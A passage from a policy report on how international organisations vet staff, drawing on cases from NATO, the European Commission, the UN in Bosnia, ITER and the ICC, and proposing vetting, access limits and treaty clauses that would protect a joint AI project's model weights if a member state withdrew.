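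Police and intelligence records are much harder to get. Belgium and any other member where she had lived would probably each send NATO a line or two and keep the files, so the service would still depend on material it could not read. But that material would come from several governments, so a single hostile one could no longer decide the outcome. The service would still lack records of her life in her home country, and that could sharply reduce its chance of catching a spy.

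Investigators can often telephone a former professor abroad without much formality. If they question residents in person without the state's permission, however, it may treat them as spies. Friendly members could give permission by treaty. The analyst's government would refuse, and a neighbour who talked about her on the phone might suffer for it. The investigators would do better to look for people who knew her and have since moved abroad.

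NATO's members could let the service decide who is cleared, but they would have to change the security agreement, under which each state clears its own nationals. They would need to do so before any dispute began, since a government under suspicion could block the change. They would also have to trust the service's decisions, since a government that doubted them could withhold its best documents from anyone cleared only by the service.

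If NATO vetted its own staff, appeals might work better than they do now, because its tribunal could review NATO's decisions but cannot review a national finding. The tribunal would need to see the evidence, including any that a national intelligence service had supplied on condition that it not be shared further. One way to handle such evidence is to use special advocates, as Britain does. Someone would also have to issue clearances to the judges and advocates.

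An international organisation's vetting files are normally inviolable as part of its archives, so the host state's police and courts cannot seize them. This legal status does not protect them from a hacker or a corrupt archivist.

### The European Commission's investigators

The European Commission has gone further than most organisations towards vetting its own staff. Agreements with Belgium, Luxembourg and Italy confirm that it is responsible for security at its main sites, according to *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015). Under the Decision, specially mandated staff may run background checks on anyone with access to the Commission's buildings or information, including commissioners, seconded experts and trainees. They may read the person's personnel file and use any source available to the Commission, taking the source's reliability into account.

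In counter-intelligence cases and suspected leaks, the head of the human resources department can order a full inquiry. Investigators may then search offices, computers, log files and telephone traffic data. They can remove people from the premises or ban them temporarily, but must let them contact a lawyer. The Decision gives investigators no power to search a home or demand bank records, and some measures may need an order from a judge in the host state. These limits help explain why the Commission's inquiry into the Hungarian network could not establish who had given the orders.

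The European Commission's counter-intelligence section is small. *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) describes a section of 14 people, and *Make a Difference* (2026), a notice for a security officer, describes one of 12. Its work includes espionage investigations, briefings, liaison with national services, and individual security screenings and checks.

According to the 2025 notice, the wider unit also screens all Commission staff who hold a non-European nationality. Since officials must normally be citizens of a member state, most of these people are presumably dual nationals. The notice does not describe what the screening involves, but it shows that the Commission already checks some employees itself because of their nationality. This screening would not have covered a Hungarian with no other nationality.

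If another member turned hostile, the Commission could probably extend the screening to that state's citizens without new legislation, because the 2015 Decision covers all staff. It could use the results to change someone's duties or keep them off the premises, but an access authorisation would still require a national finding.

The investigators themselves depend on national vetting. Both notices call for a SECRET clearance or willingness to obtain one through the candidate's own state, so that state can keep its citizens off the team. A state can also propose candidates. For the seconded post, the Commission accepted only applications sent through official channels, normally the country's mission to the EU. E., the Hungarian intelligence officer who moved to an EU counter-intelligence unit, had previously worked at such a mission. An independent vetting service would need permanent investigators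 who did not owe their posts or their next promotion to a member state. The 2026 post, however, has a contract of at most six years and calls for experience in a security or intelligence service, so many applicants probably have a national service to return to.

### Certifying the police in Bosnia

The United Nations vetted most of Bosnia's police after the war there ended in 1995. At the end of the war, the country had about 44,000 police personnel, three times as many as in peacetime. They were divided by ethnic group, and some had taken part in war crimes. The UN mission, which stayed until the end of 2002, had to decide who was fit to serve.

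Officers first registered, then went through an initial screening for provisional authorisation and a more thorough check for full certification. According to the United Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the mission looked at officers' wartime conduct, professional record, education, citizenship and criminal record. It also checked whether they were living in homes that belonged to refugees. It registered 23,751 officers, provisionally authorised 16,803 and certified 15,786.

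The mission had powers that no ordinary employer has. *On Mount Olympus*, by the European Stability Initiative (ESI), explains that agreements with Bosnia's two regional governments made UN certification a condition of police service and obliged those governments to carry out the UN police commissioner's instructions. ESI is a think tank that has been highly critical of the process. The UN Security Council also authorised the commissioner to request the dismissal of any officer who failed to cooperate or to respect democratic policing. From December 1996 his staff could investigate human rights abuses independently of the local police, but Human Rights Watch found that the mission's leaders largely failed to use this power in the first year.

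The mission had 2,027 international police officers in the country at full strength and cost about $150 million a year at its height. Two Dutch investigators worked with the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal in The Hague, and a credible mention in a witness statement could be enough to disqualify an officer. Other staff wrote to hundreds of schools across the former Yugoslavia to verify diplomas. A former employee told ESI that the mission had checked the credentials of only 20–30% of officers. If that is right, the mission accepted most officers' claims about their schooling without checking them, despite having thousands of people in the country and formal authority over the governments.

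Most of the UN's criteria concerned past conduct, which leaves witnesses and documents. The UN did not have to decide whether an officer was secretly working for a foreign service. An investigator has less evidence for predicting what the analyst would do if her government threatened her father.

The UN mission's worst failure was over appeals. ESI counts 793 officers whom the UN declared unfit, which barred them from police work for life. A rejected officer received a letter that might briefly state the reasons but usually left out the evidence. In May 2002 the mission introduced a review, for which officers had 14 days to apply, later cut to eight. The mission conducted the review itself, and officers had no right to appear. UN News (2002) reported that the mission was still insisting in November that everyone denied certification had a right of appeal.

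The mission began its final round of certification in August 2002 and closed on 31 December, leaving at least 150 cases unfinished. Once it had closed, rejected officers had no one there to complain to. According to Scoop, more than 150 had gone to the Bosnian courts by March 2004, and one had got his job back. International officials told the courts that they had no authority to overturn a UN decision. Yet according to December 2003 notes of the High Representative, the senior international official in Bosnia, there might have been errors of law or fact. The Council of Europe's constitutional law experts found that the process had violated human rights.

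The number of people affected is uncertain. In a letter to the United Nations (2006), Bosnia reported some 598 officers without certificates, about 200 fewer than ESI's estimate. The mission's own totals show that 1,017 more officers received provisional authorisation than full certification. Officers who resigned or retired may account for part of the difference.

An independent vetting service would also be tempted to judge its own mistakes. Staff of international organisations usually can't sue their employer in national courts, so unless they could appeal to an outside tribunal, an analyst who failed vetting could be worse off than a British civil servant who did.

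### Checks by the host state

An organisation can also leave vetting to its host country. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a joint project of the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under its founding treaty, ITER must follow French law on nuclear safety and protection against malicious acts. French law lets operators of sensitive sites ask the state to check a person's background before letting them in. The operator receives an opinion and decides whether to admit the person.

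If France applies these rules to ITER as it does to other nuclear sites, a Russian engineer can enter the site without Moscow vouching for him, and Moscow cannot end his access by withdrawing a certificate. France searches its own files and can ask its allies. This is a practical solution for seven partners who would never accept one another's clearances, though it works best for people who have lived in France for some time.

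The check covers only entry to a site, which is a narrower question than access to secrets. ITER's partners share most of the technology they develop together, so a dishonest engineer there has less to steal than a dishonest analyst at NATO.

### The Russian intern at the International Criminal Court

A host state can also stop someone the organisation has already accepted. In early 2022 the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague was expecting an intern named Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian with a degree from a well-known American university. When he arrived in the Netherlands at the start of April, border officials refused him entry and put him on the first flight back to Brazil.

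The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), identified a prospective intern at the International Criminal Court (ICC) as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It sent an official report to the Dutch immigration service and informed the court. The ICC was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the Georgian war of 2008. As an intern, Cherkasov would have had access to its building and computer systems. The AIVD thought he could also have recruited sources and perhaps influenced criminal proceedings.

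Sergey Cherkasov's papers would have passed most employers' checks. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, Brazilian offices had issued his identity documents and passport after he lied to them. His degree was real, and he had been building the false identity for more than a decade. He carried a five-page summary of an invented childhood that explained his accent and his dislike of fish.

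The weak points in his story were mostly in Brazil. An office there had issued his birth certificate in 2009, for a birth supposedly in 1989. The death certificate of the woman named as his mother listed no children, and a close relative of hers had never heard of her having a son. The hospital he gave as his birthplace no longer existed. A vetting service in The Hague could have found this out only if Brazilian officials had helped it or let its investigators interview the relative.

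The organisation could perhaps have spotted one contradiction on its own. In his application to the American university, Cherkasov wrote that he had lost both parents early in childhood, but in his cover story his father was still alive when Cherkasov came to Brazil as an adult. An investigator who obtained the application and questioned him closely about his family might have become suspicious. That would be a lot of work to vet an intern, and the investigator would still not have known that he was Russian.

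It is not public how the Dutch identified him, and CBS News noted that the American complaint does not explain it. They may have found him themselves or received a warning from an ally. Either way, the court needed a government with intelligence sources to warn it. An organisation without such sources can check what candidates tell it, but an intelligence service that spends years on a false identity prepares for those checks.

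The case does not support national vetting either. From January 2020 Cherkasov applied for a range of jobs under his Brazilian name, including some at the UN and some at American companies that required a clearance. Brazil was his parent state on paper and had no wish to help Russia, but its officials gave him a passport. If the ICC had asked Brazil to vouch for him, the result would have depended on whether someone compared the certificates or only confirmed that the passport was valid.

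The court could not punish him, but Brazil convicted him of fraud in July 2022 and sentenced him to 15 years, which an appeal court later reduced. In July 2026 Brazil authorised his expulsion while both the United States and Russia were seeking his extradition, according to Agence France-Presse's *Brazil authorizes expulsion of Russian accused of espionage* (2026). Russia says he is a heroin smuggler. It is now offering to exchange him for a Brazilian beach soccer player held in a Russian penal colony, according to Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report.

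### Costs and times

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most background investigations for the American government. DCSA (2025) lists its prices from October 2026, which are unchanged from the year before. An investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs $5,890, or $6,240 for defence customers, whose price includes the clearance decision. For a Secret clearance, the prices are $455 and $735. The agency adds $990 if a case needs checks abroad. Continuous monitoring afterwards costs $83 to $95 a year.

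Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff, half of whom need the higher level of clearance and half the lower. Suppose also that every case needs checks abroad, and that the organisation could buy the whole service at the American defence price.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Top Secret investigations | 500 × ($6,240 + $990) | $3.6 million |
| 500 Secret investigations | 500 × ($735 + $990) | $0.9 million |
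| Monitoring, each year | 1,000 × $95 | $0.1 million |

The first-year estimate of about $4.6 million is almost certainly too low for an independent service. DCSA can vet someone for Secret at $455 because most of the work is searching American databases. It charges $424 to send an investigator to interview a single acquaintance. A service without such databases would have to use interviews to learn much of what DCSA looks up, even for the lower level.

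A second estimate is based on investigators' workload and cost. It assumes that all 1,000 staff get a full investigation, that one investigator completes 20 a year, and that each investigator costs $200,000 a year, including travel, translation and support. The work would take 50 investigator-years and cost $10 million. Spread over a five-year cycle, it would need ten investigators and $2 million a year. The workload and cost figures are guesses, and if each case took twice as long, the annual cost would double to $4 million. Secure computers, lawyers and an appeal body would cost extra.

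Even $4 million a year is only $4,000 per employee, a small fraction of the cost of employing an international official, so an organisation that handles valuable secrets could afford it. At the same rate, the Commission's 12 counter-intelligence staff could investigate 240 people a year if they did no other work.

Time is a more serious constraint. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of American high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret clearance, took an average of 109 days against a target of 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The fastest 90% of moderate-risk investigations, which include those for Secret clearance, took an average of 59 days against a target of 20. These figures exclude the time then taken to decide whether to grant clearance.

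Britain aims to finish 85% of its most thorough investigations within 95 days and 85% of the simpler ones within 25. The NAO, the country's public spending watchdog, reported in *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* that it missed these targets for long periods from 2021. In November 2025 the responsible minister, Dan Jarvis, said that UK Security Vetting was consistently meeting its targets again. He told parliament the following April that the government does not publish detailed figures (Jarvis 2026, *Defence*). Australia's national vetting agency reports that clearances for access up to SECRET took 70 days over the past year, exactly the target (AGSVA 2026).

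All three countries can search their own records, so an independent service would probably take longer. If NATO had ten investigators who could each handle 20 cases a year, re-vetting 200 people from a departing state would take them a year, and they could vet no one else in that time. Withdrawal from NATO's security agreement also takes a year.

### The case for an independent service

The first attraction of in-house vetting is a single standard. One service would ask all staff the same questions, including one about divided loyalties that a national service has little reason to ask, and would judge the answers by the same threshold.

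Critics can reply that a common standard means little if the evidence is uneven. The service would know a great deal about a Belgian who had always lived in Belgium and very little about a recruit from a country with poor records or an unhelpful government. If it demanded the same certainty about both, it would reject more people from the second country. If it accepted less certainty about the second recruit, it would be applying two standards. A single procedure also has the same weaknesses for every applicant, so a rival that learned how to pass it could send people of any nationality.

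A better argument for an independent service is continuity, because the analyst's clearance would no longer depend on whether her government belonged to the alliance, and nobody would have to find her a sponsor within a year. NATO would also have its own file on her. If the service had investigated her in 2023, it could have interviewed her teachers and former colleagues while her government still allowed it, and compared their accounts with what it heard in 2026.

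This advantage depends on starting early. If NATO created the service in response to a defection, it would begin vetting the analyst only after the best evidence about her was out of reach. To have the service in place earlier, members would have to pay for it and let strangers question their citizens during years when their own clearances seemed to work well. If her government had been secretly hostile in 2023, some of what the service collected then would also be false.

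The service could also protect staff whose clearances are revoked for political reasons. If a hostile government withdrew a clearance, NATO would weigh the government's letter alongside other evidence and would no longer have to remove the employee. This would have done little for a Turkish officer in 2016, since his post belonged to Turkey, but a direct employee could have stayed. The Romanian who lost his job at eu-LISA could have asked the agency's own investigators to consider that Romanian law had cleared his record.

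The service might not be able to tell a vindictive revocation from an honest one, because the government might give no reasons, or reasons that nobody could verify. If the head of the service kept the analyst on against her own government's warning and she turned out to be a spy, he would have to explain that to 31 allies, whereas hardly anyone outside the service would hear of it if he removed her and she was innocent. Officials in that position tend to play safe, so the power to overrule a revocation could go unused for years. A panel that shared the responsibility, and a tribunal that made the service justify removals too, would help to correct this bias towards removal.

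### The case against, and the replies

The lack of records is the most damaging objection. The ICC case suggests that a service working only from documents and interviews would miss a well-prepared intelligence officer. It would be better at detecting ordinary problems such as debts, lies about qualifications and careless handling of documents, but a good personnel office already catches some of those.

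Supporters can answer that the service could keep using national vetting. It could ask the parent state for its finding, as now, ask the host state and other members as well, and then decide for itself. NATO would lose nothing while the parent state was friendly, and only one of several sources once it turned hostile. This is a sensible answer, but the service would still not be fully independent, because it would need information from other governments. If only one other country knew much about the analyst, the service would in practice be relying on that country.

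A central service would also create a single store of files worth stealing. At present each government keeps the files on its own citizens, so a member that turns hostile has only those. One theft from a central NATO service would expose people of every nationality, all with access to secrets. An insider like Herman Simm, if put in charge of the service, could tell Moscow about the debts of officials from 32 countries.

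The service could reduce the damage by keeping fewer records. It might destroy interview notes after each decision, store the remaining files offline, and require two officers of different nationalities to open one. But the notes from 2023 that would show a change in the analyst's circumstances are the same notes a thief would want, and if the service destroyed them, it would lose much of the continuity that justified its creation.

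The remaining worry is that a government that supplies the evidence for vetting could come to decide who works for the organisation. The host state could do this because it controls the border, knows most about people who live there and is the easiest government to consult. The largest member could too, because it probably has the best intelligence service and could lend the most experienced investigators. At the ICC, the Dutch authorities kept out an intern whom the court had accepted. The published evidence suggests they were right, but the court had no part in the decision, and a less scrupulous host could use the same power against an official whose work it disliked.

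Members could bar the vetting service from refusing clearance solely on the basis of one state's secret information. They could also appoint the head of the service for a single fixed term, limit how many investigators come from any one country, and pay the investigators from the common budget. The rule about secret information would be the hardest to keep. Sometimes only one government knows that a candidate is a spy and it cannot share the proof, so under the rule the service would have to clear the candidate.

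## Vetting arrangements for a joint AI project

The founders of a joint AI project would have an advantage over NATO because they could agree what happens to a departing member's citizens before any member had given the others a reason to distrust it. They would also have more to lose, because one copy of the model weights could give a rival most of what the project had built.

### Projects and proposals up to December 2026

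The nearest thing to a joint project so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

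Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a news summary written by AI, describes the lab as open and non-profit. Published research needs no clearance, but even an open lab may have unpublished weights and access to public supercomputers. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reports on earlier plans for what seems to be the same lab. The planners wanted its research to lead to new companies, so they expected some staff to leave and use what they had learned.

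More ambitious projects have only been proposed. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a "highly secure" consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced development. A state that left on hostile terms would probably reject the ban too, so it could use anything its citizens brought home from the consortium.

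In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers but too little computing power to compete alone with the United States or China. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than these two, and hope to "call home" many of them to a few core facilities. The memo does not cover vetting or a member's withdrawal. But they expect researchers to join partly to serve their homelands, and if a homeland turned hostile, the same motive could lead its researchers to help it against the project.

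*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses defection in more detail, but mainly defection by the United States. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half the computing power, and one or more companies would develop the AI under contract.

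To prevent an American takeover, the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres with kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought wants very strong information security but concedes that involving more countries could make it harder to achieve. Its draft treaty has no clause on vetting staff or on withdrawal.

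Politicians use the phrase "CERN for AI" loosely. Ursula von der Leyen applied it to a plan for shared computing centres, according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. The most detailed version is *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It has two security tiers. Partner institutions across Europe would do most of the less sensitive research, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work with very little outside collaboration. Partners' access would depend on how far the project trusted them and what clearances they held. The chapters on research, governance and membership do not settle who would issue those clearances.

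CFG would also let the project discipline its members. A state that passed on technology without permission, for instance, could lose its votes, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. This comes closest of these proposals to a rule for a defecting member, but it doesn't cover the state's citizens on the staff.

Under CFG's plan, the project would decide in advance which advances in AI should trigger wider clearances and stricter vetting. This would spare researchers a long investigation while the models were fairly harmless. But CFG expects the project to make such changes under tremendous pressure, and thorough American investigations were taking more than three months in late 2025. If vetting began only when a model became dangerous, the project would have to stop work for months or let unvetted people keep handling the model. The trigger should therefore come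 early, perhaps a year before the project expects to build a dangerous model.

The original CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its results and has little need for clearances, but it has had to break with a hostile state. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status, and it ended their cooperation agreement on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists affiliated with Russian institutions lost their access. CERN based access on employer rather than nationality, so Russians who worked for institutions elsewhere could continue. The break took more than two and a half years, which would be far too slow for a project that has to protect model weights.

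### Weights, methods and company staff

A spy in a joint AI project could steal a working product by copying the model's weights, which is a different risk from a spy at NATO revealing what the alliance knows or plans. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it could be copied out in under half an hour. The thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, but a government could probably get them, and the project could not switch off the copy.

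The IAEA protects nuclear secrets partly by keeping inspectors from learning more than they need. A joint AI project can only partly copy this approach, because its staff have to know a great deal to build anything. Many researchers could work on a model through an interface that lets them run experiments but not download the weights. Engineers who maintain the computers would need deeper access.

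Staff also remember methods. An engineer who has spent three years training models knows which approaches worked and, just as usefully, which expensive ones failed. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so much of this knowledge is unpublished. She keeps it when she loses her clearance. Stolen weights may lose much of their commercial value within a year as better models appear, although they could remain dangerous. Her knowledge could also help a rival build the next model.

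Many of the staff would come from companies, and probably few would have a national clearance. Those who had moved abroad for work would be as hard to vet as other expatriates. Under Forethought's plan, staff from companies might remain employees of a contractor such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The project would then need the right to suspend a contractor's employee directly, because the company might be reluctant to lose a leading engineer in the middle of a training run.

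### How AI developers deal with insiders

In May 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways to steal model weights and set out five levels of security. The highest, Security Level 5, should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, give fewer people access and set up programmes against insider threats.

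Specialists are still working out how to reach Level 5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of about 50 people who are trying to identify the obstacles and build prototypes. The group includes decision makers at AI labs, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government representatives.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced stronger protections in May 2025. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. At one megabyte per second, the two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy. A thief who could compress it to a quarter of its size would need about six days. This kind of limit gives security staff time to notice a theft if they are watching for one. But Anthropic's policy did not require these protections to stop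 sophisticated insiders, and a hostile member state could send such people to a joint project.

Limits on large data transfers do little to protect methods. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and data centres while involved with two technology companies in China. He copied information from the files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Documents like these are tiny compared with model weights, so a limit designed to slow the theft of weights would probably not have stopped him.

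Companies publish more about technical controls than about how they vet their employees, so outsiders cannot tell whether a joint project could rely on a company's earlier checks or would have to repeat them.

### Five ways to protect the project

Suppose a joint project has 1,000 staff, and a member state that supplies 150 of them announces that it will leave in a year and work with a rival. Forty of the 150 can reach the systems that hold the model weights. The project employs all 150 directly, so their government cannot simply post them elsewhere.

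The project could start quickly if it relied on national clearances alone, because its members already have investigators, records and the power to prosecute. For the 150, however, the departing government controls all of these. It can keep its own agents cleared and revoke the clearances of people who refuse to help it.

**The host state could vet all staff**, whatever their nationality. It could interview people in person, look into their recent lives and prosecute thefts on its own soil, and a departing state could not revoke its decisions. France's checks at ITER are the nearest model, although they cover only entry to the site. The drawback is that one member would gain more power. If the United States vetted the staff of Forethought's project as well as holding most of the votes, the other members would have little protection against a hostile American government.

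**Approval by two or more members.** At least one approving state would have to be a country other than the parent state, so no government could place an agent on its own. Suppose each state's check catches 60% of hostile applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones, and the states make their mistakes independently. Two checks would then catch 84% of hostile applicants and refuse almost 10% of honest ones. If the parent state is hostile, only the second state's check would be useful. The benefit would also be smaller if the second state merely read the first state's file, which is likely when the applicant has never lived in the second state.

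With an independent vetting service, the project's own investigators would already have files on the 150 and could begin new interviews without asking any government. But they would lack police and intelligence records from the departing state, and a well-prepared spy might pass.

**Limits on access and removal** work even when the vetting was wrong. The project could give very few people access to the weights and require two of them to act together. The table gives the chance that the departing state has enough willing people in the right posts. It assumes that the state has recruited or coerced 5% of its citizens on the staff, as in the example of an organisation with 200 staff from one country.

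| Citizens of the departing state who can reach the weights | Chance of a theft if one person can act alone | Chance if two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 60% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |

These figures rest on the assumptions that each person decides independently and that everyone who is willing tries and succeeds, so they overstate the danger. They still show that a two-person rule achieves little if the departing state has many people with access, because its intelligence service can introduce its two agents to each other. The project could require the two people to come from different member states, so that the departing state would also have to recruit or deceive someone from another country.

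Access limits slow research, and the engineers who run the controls may know how to bypass them. The limits also don't stop staff from sharing methods they remember.

### The first day, the first month and the first year

The table assumes that the founding treaty gave the project the necessary powers. For the independent service, it also assumes ten investigators who each complete 20 cases a year.

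| Arrangement | First day | First month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National clearances alone | The 150 clearances remain valid, but the project can withhold access | The departing state may revoke loyal employees' clearances; other members look for people they could sponsor | Only people whom another member has cleared can keep working on secrets in the long run |
| Vetting by the host state | The host's clearances stand, and it can keep suspects off the site | The host searches its records again and opens full investigations | It has probably reached a decision on long-term residents; recent arrivals remain difficult |
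| Approval by two or more members | Each person still has one approval from a loyal member | The project looks for a second sponsor for each person | People with two approvals from the remaining members keep their access |
| Independent vetting service | The service can suspend access and begin interviews | It completes about 17 cases | It has re-vetted all 150, without new records from their home country |
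| Limits on access and removal | The project cuts the 40 off from the weights | It changes passwords and keys, and checks who copied what | The weights are still protected, but departing staff may have taken methods with them |

The departing government chooses when to announce its withdrawal, so if it wanted the weights, it would probably try to take them beforehand, while its citizens still had access. The project therefore needs its limits in place from the start, and one of its first jobs after the announcement is to search several months of access records. It should also stop all transfers of weights for a few days, whoever requests them, because the departing state may have recruited people of other nationalities.

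*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns an American government project, recommends detailed plans for emergencies such as the theft of model weights. A joint project could prepare a similar plan for a member's withdrawal and rehearse it with different countries named as the one leaving, so that nobody took the exercise as an accusation.

With nine founding members, Forethought's rule would require six to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights. If one left, the remaining eight could still decrypt them, and the departing state could not do so with its part of the key alone. The eight should still encrypt the weights again and issue new parts of the key, in case other founders left later. Kill switches could stop the computers in any data centre in the departing state, but would not erase copies that somebody had already decrypted. While a model is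 running, its weights are normally decrypted in the computers' memory, where an engineer with enough access might reach them.

No full investigation is likely to finish in the first month. The independent service would need about ten weeks to investigate the 40 people who had access to the weights, and nine months to investigate all 150. In the meantime, most of them could work on published research or older models, if their managers could find enough for them to do.

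Dismissing all 150 would be a serious mistake, because the hostile government could put those who went home to work for the rival. Even if the project kept them, their government might order them home, as Turkey did with its officers at NATO. Forethought lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats other countries could use to bring the United States into an international project. A government leaving the joint project could threaten it with the same ban.

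It would be better to pay them to stay. AI companies already do something similar. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-compete clauses of up to a year while continuing to pay them. If each of the 150 cost $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, keeping them all would cost $75 million a year. That is about 7% of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2026. If their residence permits depended on their jobs, the host state would also have to let them remain. Some would still leave, particularly if their parents were under pressure at home.

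### Which arrangements can be combined

The project should introduce limits on access first, and it can combine them with any form of vetting. They are the only arrangement that protects the weights on the first day without relying on a correct judgement about anyone. They also help when a member stays in the project while secretly serving a rival, because they work even if nobody notices the betrayal.

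Host-state checks could then cover all 1,000 staff, with the parent state's opinion as additional evidence. For the few dozen people with access to the weights, the project could require approval from two member states. The host could be one of them, unless it was also the person's parent state. Applying the two-member rule to everyone would exclude many honest recruits, most of whom would never have access to the weights.

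A small independent service could collect these opinions, interview the staff and make the final decision. The treaty would have to specify what happens when the service disagrees with a member. One workable rule would let any approving state bar a person from access to the weights, while the project would decide on her other work and her employment. A departing state could then do less harm to a loyal engineer, and a member with secret evidence could still protect the weights without revealing that evidence.

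This combination would suit a project on the scale CFG has in mind, €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. A smaller open laboratory might reasonably manage with employer checks and access limits until it had model weights it was unwilling to publish.

### Clauses for the founding treaty

The table lists six clauses that the treaty would need. The periods are suggestions, and the precedents come from the organisations this report has described.

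| Clause | What it would provide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to suspend access | The head of the project may suspend anyone's access at once, or that of all citizens of a departing member for 30 days; the other members may extend this | Partly new. The Commission's 2022 proposal would allow an institution to suspend individuals, but not a whole nationality |
| Expiry of a departing state's clearances | They no longer count for access to weights from the day of notice, or for other secrets after 90 days | New. NATO's rules set no such date |
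| Interim access | Someone whom another member has already approved may do less sensitive work during re-vetting | Partly new. NATO and the Commission allow temporary access, but normally involve the parent state |
| Re-vetting | The project investigates the affected staff with help from the remaining members, beginning with those closest to the weights | Partly new. The UN re-vetted Bosnia's police, but they were not its own staff |
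| Appeal | An outside tribunal may review the evidence, restore access and award compensation | Partly new. Staff tribunals exist and Britain uses special advocates, but NATO's tribunal cannot review a national finding |
| Custody of files | The project keeps its own vetting files and sends nothing further to the departing state; two officers of different nationalities must open each file together | Partly new. International organisations' archives are already inviolable, but national authorities keep most vetting files |

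The expiry clause would probably be the hardest to negotiate, since it affects people who have done nothing wrong. Ninety days would give the remaining members time to approve some of them for other work, but not to finish every investigation. The treaty should say that the expiry of a clearance is not grounds for dismissal, because otherwise a government could have its independent-minded citizens dismissed simply by leaving.

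A notice of withdrawal is a clear event, but a member could also stay while helping a rival. The other members would need to be able to vote to suspend it, and the suspected state should have no vote on the matter. Suppose a suspension needs two-thirds of all votes and the suspected member holds 15%. If that member can vote, suspending it against its will takes 78% of the remaining votes. Under Forethought's draft, enforcing the project's agreements takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block action against itself with its 52%. The kill switches and the divided encryption key matter so much in that plan because the other members could not outvote the United States.

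On funding, CFG takes inspiration from CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of contributions before they can leave. A long commitment protects the budget, but it could also keep a hostile government inside the project for years. The treaty should therefore let the project suspend a member's access to secrets while still requiring it to contribute. The government would surely object to paying for work it could not see, and might stop paying despite the treaty.

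A departing state might also claim a copy of the weights because it had helped pay for them. Forethought's draft addresses this by making the project the owner of the models. The treaty could add that a state's share never includes a right to a copy, and that a departing state may receive money instead. These terms would settle the legal claim, but the project would still need the access limits to keep the weights from a state that ignored the treaty.
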